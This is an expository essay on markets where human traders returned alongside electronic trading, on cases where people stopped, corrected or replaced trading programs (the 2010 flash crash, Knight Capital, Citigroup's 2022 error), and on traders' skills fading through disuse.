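The ring was still open in 2026. In its fee schedule for 1 July, LME (2026) charges 56 US cents a lot on each side of an ordinary ring trade. It still lists the ring as one of its three trading platforms, alongside its electronic system and the telephone market between members.

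The LME limited the 2026 increase in ring fees to inflation and called this a sign of its commitment to physical users (LME, 2025). But *LME to lower client fees in 2026 in bid to boost liquidity* reports that the exchange also cut clients' electronic trading and clearing fees by 7.4% to 8.5%, so the ring became relatively more expensive for them. The electronic share of volume rose in the second quarter of 2026, when the exchange handled 810,433 lots a day, its second-highest quarterly average (Mondo Visione, *LME Data Highlights*, 2026).

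Marc Bailey, chief executive of the ring dealer Sucden Financial, told Reuters that physical users valued the ring for a price "void of algos" and speculators. Hotter quotes a former head of Minmetals (UK), part of a Chinese metals group, who said that industrial firms need to talk to their brokers in a way that a screen doesn't allow, and that the ring added liquidity and reduced volatility.

Bailey's claim needs qualifying, because the ring trades at the same time as the electronic market and ring members can use both. If copper were $20 a tonne cheaper in the ring than on the screen, a dealer could buy in the ring and sell on the screen until the gap closed. Programs therefore affect the ring's prices even though none of them trades there. The ring may still weaken their influence for five minutes, or make it harder for someone to manipulate the price at the moment that matters.

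The seventeen months without a ring should have been a good test, but nobody seems to have compared the ring with a similar market that had no floor to close, as Brogaard and colleagues did for New York. An industry source told Reuters that the exchange had compiled the prices electronically during that time and "no one noticed any difference", and the exchange's own view was similar. This is a fair point against the ring, but a user paying an extra $2 a tonne because of a slightly worse price would have had no obvious way of noticing, especially in 2020 and 2021, when metal prices were moving by thousands of dollars.

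### Options pits, old and new

Metals dealers returned to a floor they already had. In American options, two exchanges have built floors where there had been none.

An option is the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) something at a fixed price, called the strike, up to a set date. A share with options at 50 strikes and 20 expiry dates has 2,000 different contracts, counting calls and puts. They form about two million pairs and about 665 billion combinations of four. Almost none of those combinations can have a buyer and a seller waiting at any given moment.

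A computer can assemble a combination from its parts, but then the customer pays the spread on each part. Suppose a fund wants to buy 5,000 calls with a strike of $100 and sell 5,000 with a strike of $110:

- The $100 call is quoted at $4.00 bid and $4.20 offered.
- The $110 call is quoted at $1.50 bid and $1.65 offered.
- Trading each part at its quoted price costs 4.20 − 1.50 = $2.70 a share.
- Halfway between the quotes, the combination would cost 4.10 − 1.575 = $2.525.

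A market maker who takes the other side of the whole combination carries much less risk than one who sells only the $100 calls, because a rise in the share price has largely offsetting effects on the two parts. The market maker might therefore agree to $2.58. Each contract covers 100 shares, so the fund saves 0.12 × 100 × 5,000 = $60,000. The quotes on the screen may also be good for only a few dozen contracts, and other traders who saw an order for 5,000 would move their prices before the fund had finished.

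On a trading floor, a broker can ask several market makers for a price, see who is interested, and haggle. MIAX Sapphire (2025), an options exchange, told the SEC in a filing that this kind of human interaction, which people use to negotiate prices for large orders and complicated, risky strategies, is hard to replicate in electronic markets. The exchange was seeking approval for a way to let brokers keep talking by video if its floor became unusable, so it had an incentive to stress the value of conversation.

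Computers still do much of the work on the MIAX floor. A broker first records the order in an electronic system, then announces it aloud to the crowd. Market makers reply by voice. Once the people on the floor have agreed on the terms, including the price and the counterparty, the broker submits the trade to the exchange's computer. No trade takes place unless the computer executes it.

Cboe runs the oldest American options floor and has traded by open outcry since 1973. It claims that its pit is the largest options pit in the world. The pit has run for most of that time, so it is more an example of survival than of return. But in 2022 Cboe paid to move it back into the Chicago Board of Trade building, where options trading had started, which suggests that Cboe didn't expect to close it soon. Cboe's best-known pit trades options on the S&P 500 index, which no other American exchange may list,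 so a rival can't take that business away by going electronic, as Frankfurt did with LIFFE's Bund contract.

BOX is a clearer case of a new niche. It opened in 2004 as an all-electronic options exchange and added a trading floor in Chicago in 2017. MIAX added a floor sooner, starting the electronic side of MIAX Sapphire in August 2024 and opening its Miami floor in September 2025.

In an announcement carried in Markets Media's *MIAX Sapphire Options Trading Floor Opens in Miami* (2025), MIAX called its Miami trading floor only the second open-outcry floor to launch in fifty years. New floors are rare now, but the claim is wrong if taken literally, because LIFFE opened its pits in London in 1982. MIAX may have meant something narrower.

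Thomas Gallagher, MIAX's chief executive, said the floor would give the company access to the 6% to 7% of options volume that people still trade in person, according to *MIAX Options Trading Floor Kicks Off in Miami Amid Market Boom* (2025), a Bloomberg report republished by Energy Connects. American options volume averaged 60 million contracts a day that August, so his estimate implies that about four million contracts a day trade on floors.

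Gallagher was promoting the floor, and his figure doesn't show how many of those trades needed a negotiation. A broker may arrive with a buyer and a seller already matched, and use the floor mainly to complete the trade under the exchange's rules. MIAX requires only one market maker to be present when a broker announces an order. When only one is there, the broker can still negotiate for the client, but there is little competition for the order.

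Exchanges also like floors for reasons unrelated to trading. MIAX's 38,400 square feet include a television studio, and Cboe has planned a "media-ready" visitor centre and two bell-ringing ceremonies a day.

Jane Street, Susquehanna, Citadel Securities and IMC all quote prices on the Miami floor, though they trade mostly by computer. Their presence is better evidence that some orders still benefit from human traders than anything the exchanges have said. If programs handled every kind of order well enough, these firms could have stayed away. Some may have gone simply because their competitors did, but staffing a pit costs money, and these firms weigh their costs carefully.

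### Treasury bonds that went back to the telephone

The best measurement of people returning comes from the market for US government bonds, where they return one bond at a time. The newest issue of a given maturity is called "on the run", and dealers trade it heavily. When the Treasury sells a replacement, the older bond goes "off the run" and its trading volume drops by more than 90%.

Michael Barclay, Terrence Hendershott and Kenneth Kotz (2006), in *Automation versus Intermediation*, compared how dealers traded a bond with one another before and after it stopped being the newest issue. Dealers could use an electronic system or a human broker, who phoned around to find someone to take the other side of the trade. The electronic systems' share of trading fell from 81% to 12% after the change, so the human brokers' share rose from 19% to 88%.

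This is stronger evidence than most comparisons between trading floors and screens because the main change is in how many people want to trade the bond. Its payments stay the same, the same dealers trade it, and both ways of trading remain available. Barclay and colleagues concluded that brokers are worth paying in quiet markets because they know who might hold a bond and be willing to sell it, even if that holder has not posted an order.

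The electronic share fell by 3.4 in log-odds, from 1.45 to −1.99. In the best-known shift away from human traders, LIFFE's share of Bund trading fell by 3.8 on the same scale between January 1997 and the early summer of 1998, so the return to people was nearly as large.

The brokers didn't gain business in absolute terms, however. Take a bond that trades $1,000 million a day while it is new, and suppose volume then falls by exactly 90%:

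| | Newest issue | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic systems | $810 million | $12 million |
| Human brokers | $190 million | $88 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | $100 million |

The brokers' volume falls by more than half, and their share rises only because the electronic systems lose almost all of theirs. People came back to a market a tenth of the size. The data are also from the early 2000s, and electronic trading has since spread to older Treasury bonds, so the 12% is not a guide to today's market.

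### The Swiss franc and the bond market in March 2020

When people come back during an emergency, their return is harder to see because it ends before anyone changes a rule or a job title. The clearest example is from 15 January 2015. The Swiss National Bank had kept the franc from rising beyond 1.20 to the euro since 2011, and that morning it dropped the cap without warning. Within half an hour a euro bought as little as 0.85 francs, before the rate settled close to one.

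Francis Breedon, Louisa Chen, Angelo Ranaldo and Nicholas Vause (2018) studied the event in *Judgement Day*, using records from a major currency trading platform that distinguished programs' orders from people's. Programs withdrew liquidity from trading in the franc, and their trades added to price swings that carried no information about the currency's value. Human traders supplied liquidity, and their trades reduced these swings. The study found no evidence that the programs spread these effects to other currencies.

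Suppose a euro will be worth 1.00 francs once everyone has absorbed the news. A fall from 1.20 to 1.00 carries information, but a further fall to 0.85 and the recovery do not. Anybody who had to sell at 0.85 lost 15% of the euro's lasting value. A person who thought 0.85 was absurd and bought at that price made money and helped end the fall.

Programs had little relevant data that morning. The cap had held for more than three years, and a program trained on that period would have learned that the rate hardly ever went below 1.20. A trader who read the announcement knew at once that the old pattern was over. Many programs also have limits that stop them from quoting when prices move too far, so some of the withdrawal may have been what their owners intended. This is one event in one market, and it may show mainly that people are useful when a rule everyone relied on suddenly disappears.

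The corporate bond market had a longer emergency in March 2020, when investors rushed to sell and dealers were reluctant to buy. The International Capital Market Association, which represents firms in the bond market, interviewed traders for *The European investment grade corporate bond secondary market & the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) and reported a move back towards dealing by telephone. Calling made sense because a price on a screen might be hours out of date, while a dealer on the telephone could say whether it would buy and how much.

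Data on American trades partly support this. *Corporate Bond Liquidity during the COVID-19 Crisis* (Kargar et al., 2021) distinguished trades in which a dealer immediately bought a bond with its own money from trades in which the dealer first looked for another customer to buy it. At the height of the selling, the cost of immediate trades rose sharply, and customers shifted towards waiting while a dealer searched. People often do this searching by telephone, but the study sorted trades by who bore the risk and did not record how the parties communicated.

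Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou, however, reported in *Anatomy of a liquidity crisis* (2021) that customers supplied more liquidity to one another through electronic trading during the crisis, though at prohibitively high cost. Some investors evidently used the telephone while others traded electronically with a wider network of strangers. The Federal Reserve's promise to support the market did more to end the crisis than either, so it is hard to say how much the return to the telephone achieved.

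### Conditions for a return

The cases have more in common than one might expect from such different markets:

| Case | How long people were away | What was hard for machines | Where the people were |
|---|---|---|---|
| London ring | 17 months | Many dates, few orders for each | At member firms, trading by screen and telephone |
| NYSE floor | 9 weeks | Large orders at the close | At the same brokers |
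| Eurodollar options pit | 5 months | Combinations of contracts | At Chicago trading firms |
| BOX and MIAX floors | No earlier floor | Large combinations of options | On other floors and at market-making firms |
| Older Treasury bonds | Until a newer bond was issued | Very little trading | At brokers, trading other bonds |
| Swiss franc | Minutes | A price with no precedent | At terminals on the same platform |

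In every case, people came back where trading was thin, complicated or unprecedented. Nobody brought them back to quote busy shares or heavily traded futures. The franc market is normally busy too, but it was almost empty for half an hour that morning.

The people were also still employed nearby, doing closely related work. The longest absence in the table is seventeen months, and London's dealers spent it trading metals for the same firms, so they didn't have to relearn the job. Firms have continued to train newcomers since. In May 2025, LME's *Application for Full Authorisation to Deal in the Ring* (2025) reported that a dealer had completed more than six months' probation. MIAX could recruit for Miami, which had no trading floor, because Philadelphia, Chicago and New York had them, and Gallagher advertised Miami's lower taxes as an immediate raise of 10% or 12% for anyone who moved. No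 case in the table involves a role whose practitioners had all left the business. A return in those circumstances may be impossible, or nobody may have had enough reason to try.

Organised users mattered for the ring but not in the other cases. Nobody campaigned for human brokers in old Treasury bonds. A dealer who wanted one could phone, whatever other dealers did. A currency trader who bought euros at 0.85 could also act alone. But the ring was useless to any one dealer unless the others came too, so somebody had to get the exchange to call them all back on the same day. Physical users and ring dealers managed this by answering a consultation in large numbers.

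Being organised isn't always enough. Chicago's livestock traders were still using their pits when CME closed them in 2015, and the pits have stayed shut. The traders had little leverage over CME because no rival exchange had a serious market in cattle futures. Metal users had more influence over the LME. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2026) describes the use of LME Official Prices in supply contracts worldwide as a key competitive advantage, because it brings physical users to the exchange to hedge. If enough of those users had stopped trusting the prices, they could have used different ones in their next contracts.

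## Human override: stopping, correcting and replacing the machine

A trader who no longer chooses each order may still have power over the program that does. An override is a person's power to stop, correct or replace a machine's decisions while it is running. Those three powers demand different things of the person who uses them:

| Power | What the person must know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
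| Stopping: halt the program, or the whole market | That something is wrong | Until the losses become unbearable |
| Correcting: change the program's orders or settings while it trades | What is wrong, and how the program will react to the change | The same, less the time it takes to find the fault |
| Replacing: do the program's work by hand | How to do the job, with current prices and working tools | As long as the machine is out of action |

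Human override gets harder as it moves from stopping a trading program to correcting it to replacing it with human traders. Someone can stop a program without understanding it, but correcting it requires knowing what went wrong, and replacing it requires a skill that the firm may have stopped using years ago.

### Five seconds in the futures market

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. SEC and CFTC staff published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September that year. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists it alongside a preliminary version and an advisory committee's recommendations.

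The sequence began with a human decision. At 2:32 pm a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts traded in one minute, its target for the next was 9,000, and if volume doubled, so did the target. Much of the volume came from high-frequency firms passing contracts back and forth among themselves, so heavy trading did not mean many real buyers. The program finished in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion the same investor had sold a similar quantity partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

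At 2:45:28 pm, Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

People had written the rule for the pause beforehand and contributed very little during it. Someone watching a screen might just have had time to send a buy order, but nobody could have found out in five seconds why prices were falling. The regulators' staff reported that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased, but that doesn't show whether people or programs sent the new orders.

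The pause may not have caused the recovery either, since prices that low might have attracted buyers anyway. Individual shares offer a rough comparison, because no rule paused them on every exchange at once. The NYSE did suspend automatic execution in a stock after a large price move, so that people on the floor could look for buyers. According to CME Group, this happened in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture that afternoon, but orders went to other venues, possibly ones with fewer buyers. The order protection rule allowed this because the NYSE's quotes in those stocks were no longer automated. Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54 pm New York time, when E-Mini futures had already been rallying for about two minutes. CME Group had an interest in making its own safeguard look effective, but the times of the trades support its account.

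Trading firms had also designed many of their programs to shut down after an extreme price move, so that traders could check whether the data were wrong and how much risk the firm was carrying. This was prudent for each firm, but together the shutdowns removed a large share of the buyers. Sell orders then reached placeholder quotes, such as a bid of one cent, which market makers posted only because they had to quote a price. Stopping the whole market gives everybody time to think without leaving some traders with nobody to trade with, as happens when firms stop one by one.

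The exchanges later cancelled trades at the worst prices, those more than 60% away from the earlier price. They had hours to think about this correction, but it was still crude. It reversed the sale of a $40 share at $15 but not at $17.

### Knight Capital: a correction that spread the fault

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until each customer had the right number of shares. On 1 August 2012 it failed to stop. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the causes went back nine years:

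- 2003: Knight stops using a SMARS function called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers.
- 2005: Programmers move the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retests the function.
- From 27 July 2012: Knight installs new code in stages, and a technician misses one of the eight servers. Nobody checks the work. The new code reuses the switch that once turned on Power Peg.
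- 1 August, 8:01 am: An internal system starts sending staff e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens. Staff don't normally review such messages, and nobody acts on them.
- 9:30 am: The market opens. On the eighth server, the switch turns on Power Peg, which no longer has a working counter and keeps sending orders for customers who already have their shares.

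In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading volume.

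Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the position grew evenly, it passed that limit in about a second. But the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from.

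Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first response to a software failure, but only the new code was keeping Power Peg switched off, so the old function could now run on those seven servers too. If the servers shared incoming orders equally, the proportion affected would have risen from one in eight to all of them.

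The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance has to weigh the cost of stopping a healthy program against the cost of letting a faulty one run. Let q be the chance that the program is faulty, r the loss per minute if it is, T the number of minutes needed to find out, and F the cost of stopping it needlessly. If stopping ends the losses at once, it is better to stop first and investigate afterwards when:

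q × r × T > (1 − q) × F

Suppose the staff think there is a 20% chance of a serious fault and expect to need 15 minutes to find it. At a loss of $10 million a minute, the left-hand side is $30 million, so they should stop first unless F, the cost of a needless stop, is more than $37.5 million. Nobody at Knight knew the loss per minute that morning, and the screen they might have read it from was unreliable. That is a good reason to settle the rule in advance, when people have time to estimate F and agree on how large an unexplained position justifies a stop.

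Knight had a warning before the 2012 failure. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery exercise after trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send erroneous orders. One of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first case under the market access rule.

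### Citigroup: half a trade, then 711 warnings

Staff at Citigroup's London broker-dealer made a smaller error of the same kind in May 2018, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large financial firms for the Bank of England. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank, so a Citigroup trader entered orders to buy and sell that number at the day's closing price, which should have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit.

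The desk that dealt with rejected orders saw only the purchase in time. It split the purchase into two smaller orders and got the first, for 2,000,000 shares, into the closing auction with no price limit. The matching sale never reached the auction. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The staff correctly fixed the problem they could see, but their monitoring system did not link related orders, and the trader had not told them that the purchase and sale were a pair.

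The firm made a much larger error on 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the trader created an order to sell about $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

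The trader did check the total. The box that showed the order's value multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 in its place. The box therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader was expecting. What followed took 35 minutes, apart from a reminder sent four hours later:

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:48 | The team that monitors internal trades is on planned leave and hands over to a desk that usually watches clients' orders |
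| 8:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 8:56 | A window lists 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. The trader overrides them without scrolling down, then confirms a total of about $196 billion |
| 8:56:40 | A VWAP program begins selling. Within six seconds, 284 alerts appear on the monitoring system |
| 9:07 | The trader notices a large and growing short position |
| 9:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
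| 9:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the covering desk. It gets no reply and follows up four hours later |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. The MSCI index of European shares outside Britain dropped just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Automatic limits prevented most of the possible damage. Blocks that no trader could override removed $248 billion of the order before it left the order-entry system. The trading system rejected another $7 billion, and its controls suspended $163 billion after selling had started. The choice of program also limited the damage, because the VWAP program had the rest of the day to sell. In nearly fourteen minutes, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. If the trader had picked a program that sold as fast as possible, noticing the mistake at 9:07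 would have helped much less.

The people whose job was to watch for errors did not find this one. During the fall, the covering desk was phoning other trading desks and reading newswires to learn why the market had dropped, and answering clients who were asking the same question. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader who made the mistake was the first to recognise it, because the position on the screen was so far from what the trader expected, while the monitors had no such expectation to compare it with.

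The warnings did little to protect Citigroup, though they let it blame the trader. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 of the 711 as blocks, and the trader could dismiss the other 646 with one click. The warning that compared the whole order with a $100 million limit didn't display the total because market data were missing. The next window did show the total, and the trader clicked "OK" anyway. People who also see warnings on ordinary trades, and have never come to harm by overriding them, will tend to keep overriding them.

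A firm limit on the total size of an order would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. Another safeguard suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the pandemic volatility of March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident two years later. This is a small example of hysteresis in a human correction, because the emergency setting remained after the volatility had passed.

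The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, after discounts for settling. The PRA's fine was the first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised on the case. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls from 2018. The firm's own audit and compliance staff had also repeatedly found weaknesses.

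### The opening auctions that New York skipped

On 24 January 2023 the NYSE began trading many of its stocks without their opening auctions. The exchange attributed this to a manual error in setting up its disaster-recovery system at the start of the day. Its computers behaved as if the auctions had already happened and went straight to continuous trading. The share prices of some well-known companies swung sharply, automatic pauses halted trading in dozens of stocks, and the exchange later cancelled thousands of trades in about 250 stocks.

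The NYSE still had people on its floor who could set opening prices by hand. But nobody can correct an auction until the computer holds it. That morning the computer skipped the auction, so the people on the floor had no chance to use their authority.

Both this failure and Knight's in October 2011 began with preparations for a disaster. A backup system gives people another way to keep operating, but they also have to configure it, and they rarely get to practise with it under normal trading conditions.

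### Two Sigma: too much power to correct

Knight's staff tried to repair a program they didn't fully understand, whereas the trouble at Two Sigma, a large New York hedge fund manager, came from a researcher who understood the programs very well. To decide what to buy and sell for its clients, the firm uses models that forecast how securities will perform.

The SEC found that Two Sigma employees had recognised weaknesses in some of these models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which altered the firm's investment decisions. Two Sigma repaid the affected funds and accounts $165 million. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties in a settlement that also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules.

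The SEC charged the researcher, Jian Wu, that September, alleging in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that he secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 to obtain millions of dollars in pay. Stempel reported for Reuters that US authorities put the gain at $23.5 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced an indictment in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* and described Wu as a fugitive. No court has tested these allegations.

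At Knight, staff could see within minutes that something was wrong. The changes at Two Sigma went on for up to 21 months, because a model with altered settings still produces trades that look reasonable one at a time. Limits on price and size can't detect such changes, but a second person who has to approve each change might. The SEC thought a simple double-check of Knight's installation could have prevented its losses too.

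However, requiring two people slows urgent corrections. A firm can reduce this conflict by letting any one of several people stop a program but nobody change it alone. A needless stop loses the firm some business, but everyone sees it happen, whereas a bad change can go unnoticed for years.

### What the rules require

American rules rely mainly on automatic limits. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, covers brokers with a direct connection to an exchange. Their systems must be designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

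Knight's case shows that a certificate can give little assurance about a firm's controls. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Knight's reviewers had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself failed.

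European rules put more weight on a person's ability to intervene. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must at all times be able to use the kill function or reach someone who can. Its monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Britain kept these requirements after it left the EU.

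A kill function would have worked well for Citigroup's error, because most of the order was still waiting to be executed. Its trader did roughly the same thing by hand, but took three and a half minutes to cancel the order after noticing the position. At the average pace of selling, about $350 million of shares were sold in that time. A faster switch would not have shortened the ten minutes before that, when nobody knew the orders were wrong even though the first alerts had arrived almost at once. It is much harder to write a rule for how quickly a person must understand an alert than for how quickly a machine must issue one.

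Knight's staff needed to cut off the program generating the orders. Cancelling the waiting orders would have helped less, because SMARS was completing about 1,500 trades a second and constantly sending more orders. Neither step would have undone the trades already made.

Circuit breakers stop trading across a whole market, including by firms that have done nothing wrong. After the flash crash, the SEC closed the gap between exchanges that had let Accenture's shares fall to a cent. Under a rule the SEC approved that June, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), a 10% move in a stock within five minutes halted trading in it for five minutes on every US exchange. Regulators later replaced this rule with price bands that move with the market. A separate rule stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close,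 and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. This rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

The right length of a pause depends on what went wrong. A few seconds may be enough to break a chain of programs reacting to one another, but after real news people need time to read it, decide what it means and perhaps telephone a client. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two US regulators made this distinction after the flash crash. The committee thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short after a major event.

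Pausing only one of several linked markets can also do harm. In 2010, such a pause sent share orders to venues with fewer buyers. When sterling plunged in October 2016, a halt in currency futures may have removed a price that other traders' programs relied on.

### Doing the machine's work by hand

There are few documented cases of people taking over from trading programs during a crisis. In the flash crash, some market makers switched to trading by hand. The regulators' staff found that these market makers could trade only some of their usual securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold. They may have judged prices as well as ever, but they could do so for only a small part of the market.

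The 212 customer orders that went wrong in Knight's failure came to fewer than five a minute, and a handful of experienced traders could have filled them by telephone or at a terminal. But SMARS normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares. During a shutdown, staff could have filled some customers' orders by hand but would have had to send most of the business elsewhere.

The Swiss franc's jump in 2015 is still the best evidence that people can replace programs at short notice. But the traders who stepped in were already dealing in the franc, so they did not have to take over a program or learn what it had been doing.

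These cases overstate how often people fail. Regulators publish accounts of disasters, but there is no public record when a trader switches off a faulty program after ten seconds or a technician finds the right correction under pressure. Automatic pauses on an exchange are public whether or not they help, so stopping is easier to study than correcting or replacing and may look better by comparison.

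Even so, the evidence is strongest for stopping the machine, especially when people set the limits in advance and the stop covers every linked market. At Citigroup, a stop that depended on someone noticing the problem worked only because the program was slow. Correcting a program while it trades has a poor record. It enlarged the loss at Knight and caused one at Citigroup in 2018. Corrections went better after trading had ended, when people could cancel trades under a written rule. Replacing the machine has worked where there were few decisions to make or where people were already doing the same job alongside it. None of these cases shows people taking over a program's full workload at the speed of today's continuous markets.

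## What happens to skills that are no longer used

The people who steadied the Swiss franc in January 2015 were already trading it that morning. A firm that handed its trading to programs ten years ago may have nobody like that to call on. Three different losses can put it in that position:

- Rust: someone who could once do the task gets worse at it for lack of practice.
- No successors: the people who can do the task leave, and the firm trains nobody to follow them.
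- Lost fit: someone can still do the task as well as ever, but the market has changed and the skill no longer works there.

Rust and a lack of successors are both forms of skill atrophy, a person's or organisation's loss of an ability through disuse. Lost fit, where a skill no longer suits the work, can happen even to someone who practises every day. Kevin Grady could tell by voice who was bidding on the far side of a New York pit, but that skill would be useless on a screen however much he practised. It matters which loss has occurred, because a rusty trader needs practice, while a firm without successors needs to hire and teach.

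### The fall in sterling on 7 October 2016

Around midnight in London on 7 October 2016, early morning in Asia, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, investigated, and its *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) attributes the fall to a combination of factors. Among them, the presence of staff who knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions "appears to have amplified the movement".

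Suppose a bank has to sell £50 million. A program that sells immediately at any price does little harm at three in the afternoon, when there are plenty of buyers, but at midnight it may use up the available bids and push the price down for everyone. An experienced trader would probably choose a program that sells more gradually, or sell by hand.

The evidence doesn't show that anybody had lost a skill, though the episode looks like atrophy. Under that explanation, people lost their feel for a thin market because programs did the routine work, and they then chose badly on the one night when the choice mattered. But the key sentence of the investigation, which Business Insider quoted in full, describes staff outside sterling's core time zone who were less experienced in trading sterling to begin with. A trader in Asia who has never handled much sterling has little skill in trading it to lose.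 Choosing between algorithms is also a skill that automation created, so nobody could have lost it by giving up trading by hand.

These staff also had lower risk limits and less appetite for risk, according to the same sentence. Once a trader who may hold at most £10 million of sterling has bought that much, they have to stop buying even if the price is absurdly low, regardless of their experience.

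The time of day is another rival explanation. BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) gave it significant weight, along with selling that mechanically amplified the fall. Some firms had to sell pounds to hedge options as the price fell, and others had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. These sales would have pushed the price down regardless of who was at the desk.

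Dealers also left the market. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) analysed about 30,000 currency derivatives trades and found that dealers' activity fell from a normal £32 million a second to £0.2 million, while spreads widened to 60 times their usual size. Trading between dealers shrank from 61% of the market to 2%, so dealers could pass on the risk from only 31% of their trades with clients. The £32 million is an average over the whole day, and trading at midnight would have been lower anyway. Even so, the figures suggest that many dealers stopped trading, which low risk limits or caution can explain as well as inexperience can.

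Showing atrophy would require evidence that these desks had once handled such conditions better and got worse because programs had taken over the work. The investigation did not discuss individual banks or traders, as The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* pointed out, so it can't connect anyone's choice of algorithm to their training. The consequences were also limited. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said no systemically important institution had made material losses.

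### Smaller and younger desks

The twelve largest global banks cut front-office staff in the main currencies by about 25% in four years, according to ForexLive's summary of a 2017 Bloomberg report. The ratio of managing directors to less experienced staff on currency desks fell from one to four in 2012 to as low as one to seven by 2017.

Together these figures imply a larger loss of experience than either does alone. A desk of 100 people with a ratio of one to four has 20 managing directors. If it shrinks to 75 people with a ratio of one to seven, it has about nine, so it loses a quarter of its staff but more than half of its managing directors. This is an upper estimate, because one to seven was the most extreme ratio and the two figures cover slightly different periods. A managing director also isn't necessarily the best trader on the desk, and a younger colleague may know more about the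 programs.

Investment firms have complained of a shortage of junior traders, whereas banks, according to Bloomberg, were short of people to teach them. Karim Awenat, a head of trading at the fund manager Invesco, said at a conference that firms had used automation to make traders handle more volume with fewer people, which had left desks short of staff, especially juniors. In The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress*, Awenat compared a trader whose automation cuts out during a disruption to someone who is suddenly in charge of a car: "You're out of practice".

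However, a head of trading has an interest in arguing for more traders, and neither account measured anyone's skill. There is very little direct evidence from trading. Nobody seems to have tested how well the same traders traded by hand before and after years of working with programs. Even then, the results would be hard to interpret because the market changed over the same years. A trader who did worse might be out of practice or might have skills that no longer suit the market. Better measurements come from fields where the task stayed the same.

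### Hands and judgement

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, argues that engineers automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable, then expect the same operators to take over when the automation fails. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may perform like a beginner after years of monitoring. A beginner's adjustments overshoot, which makes it hard to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the operator misjudged the last correction. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

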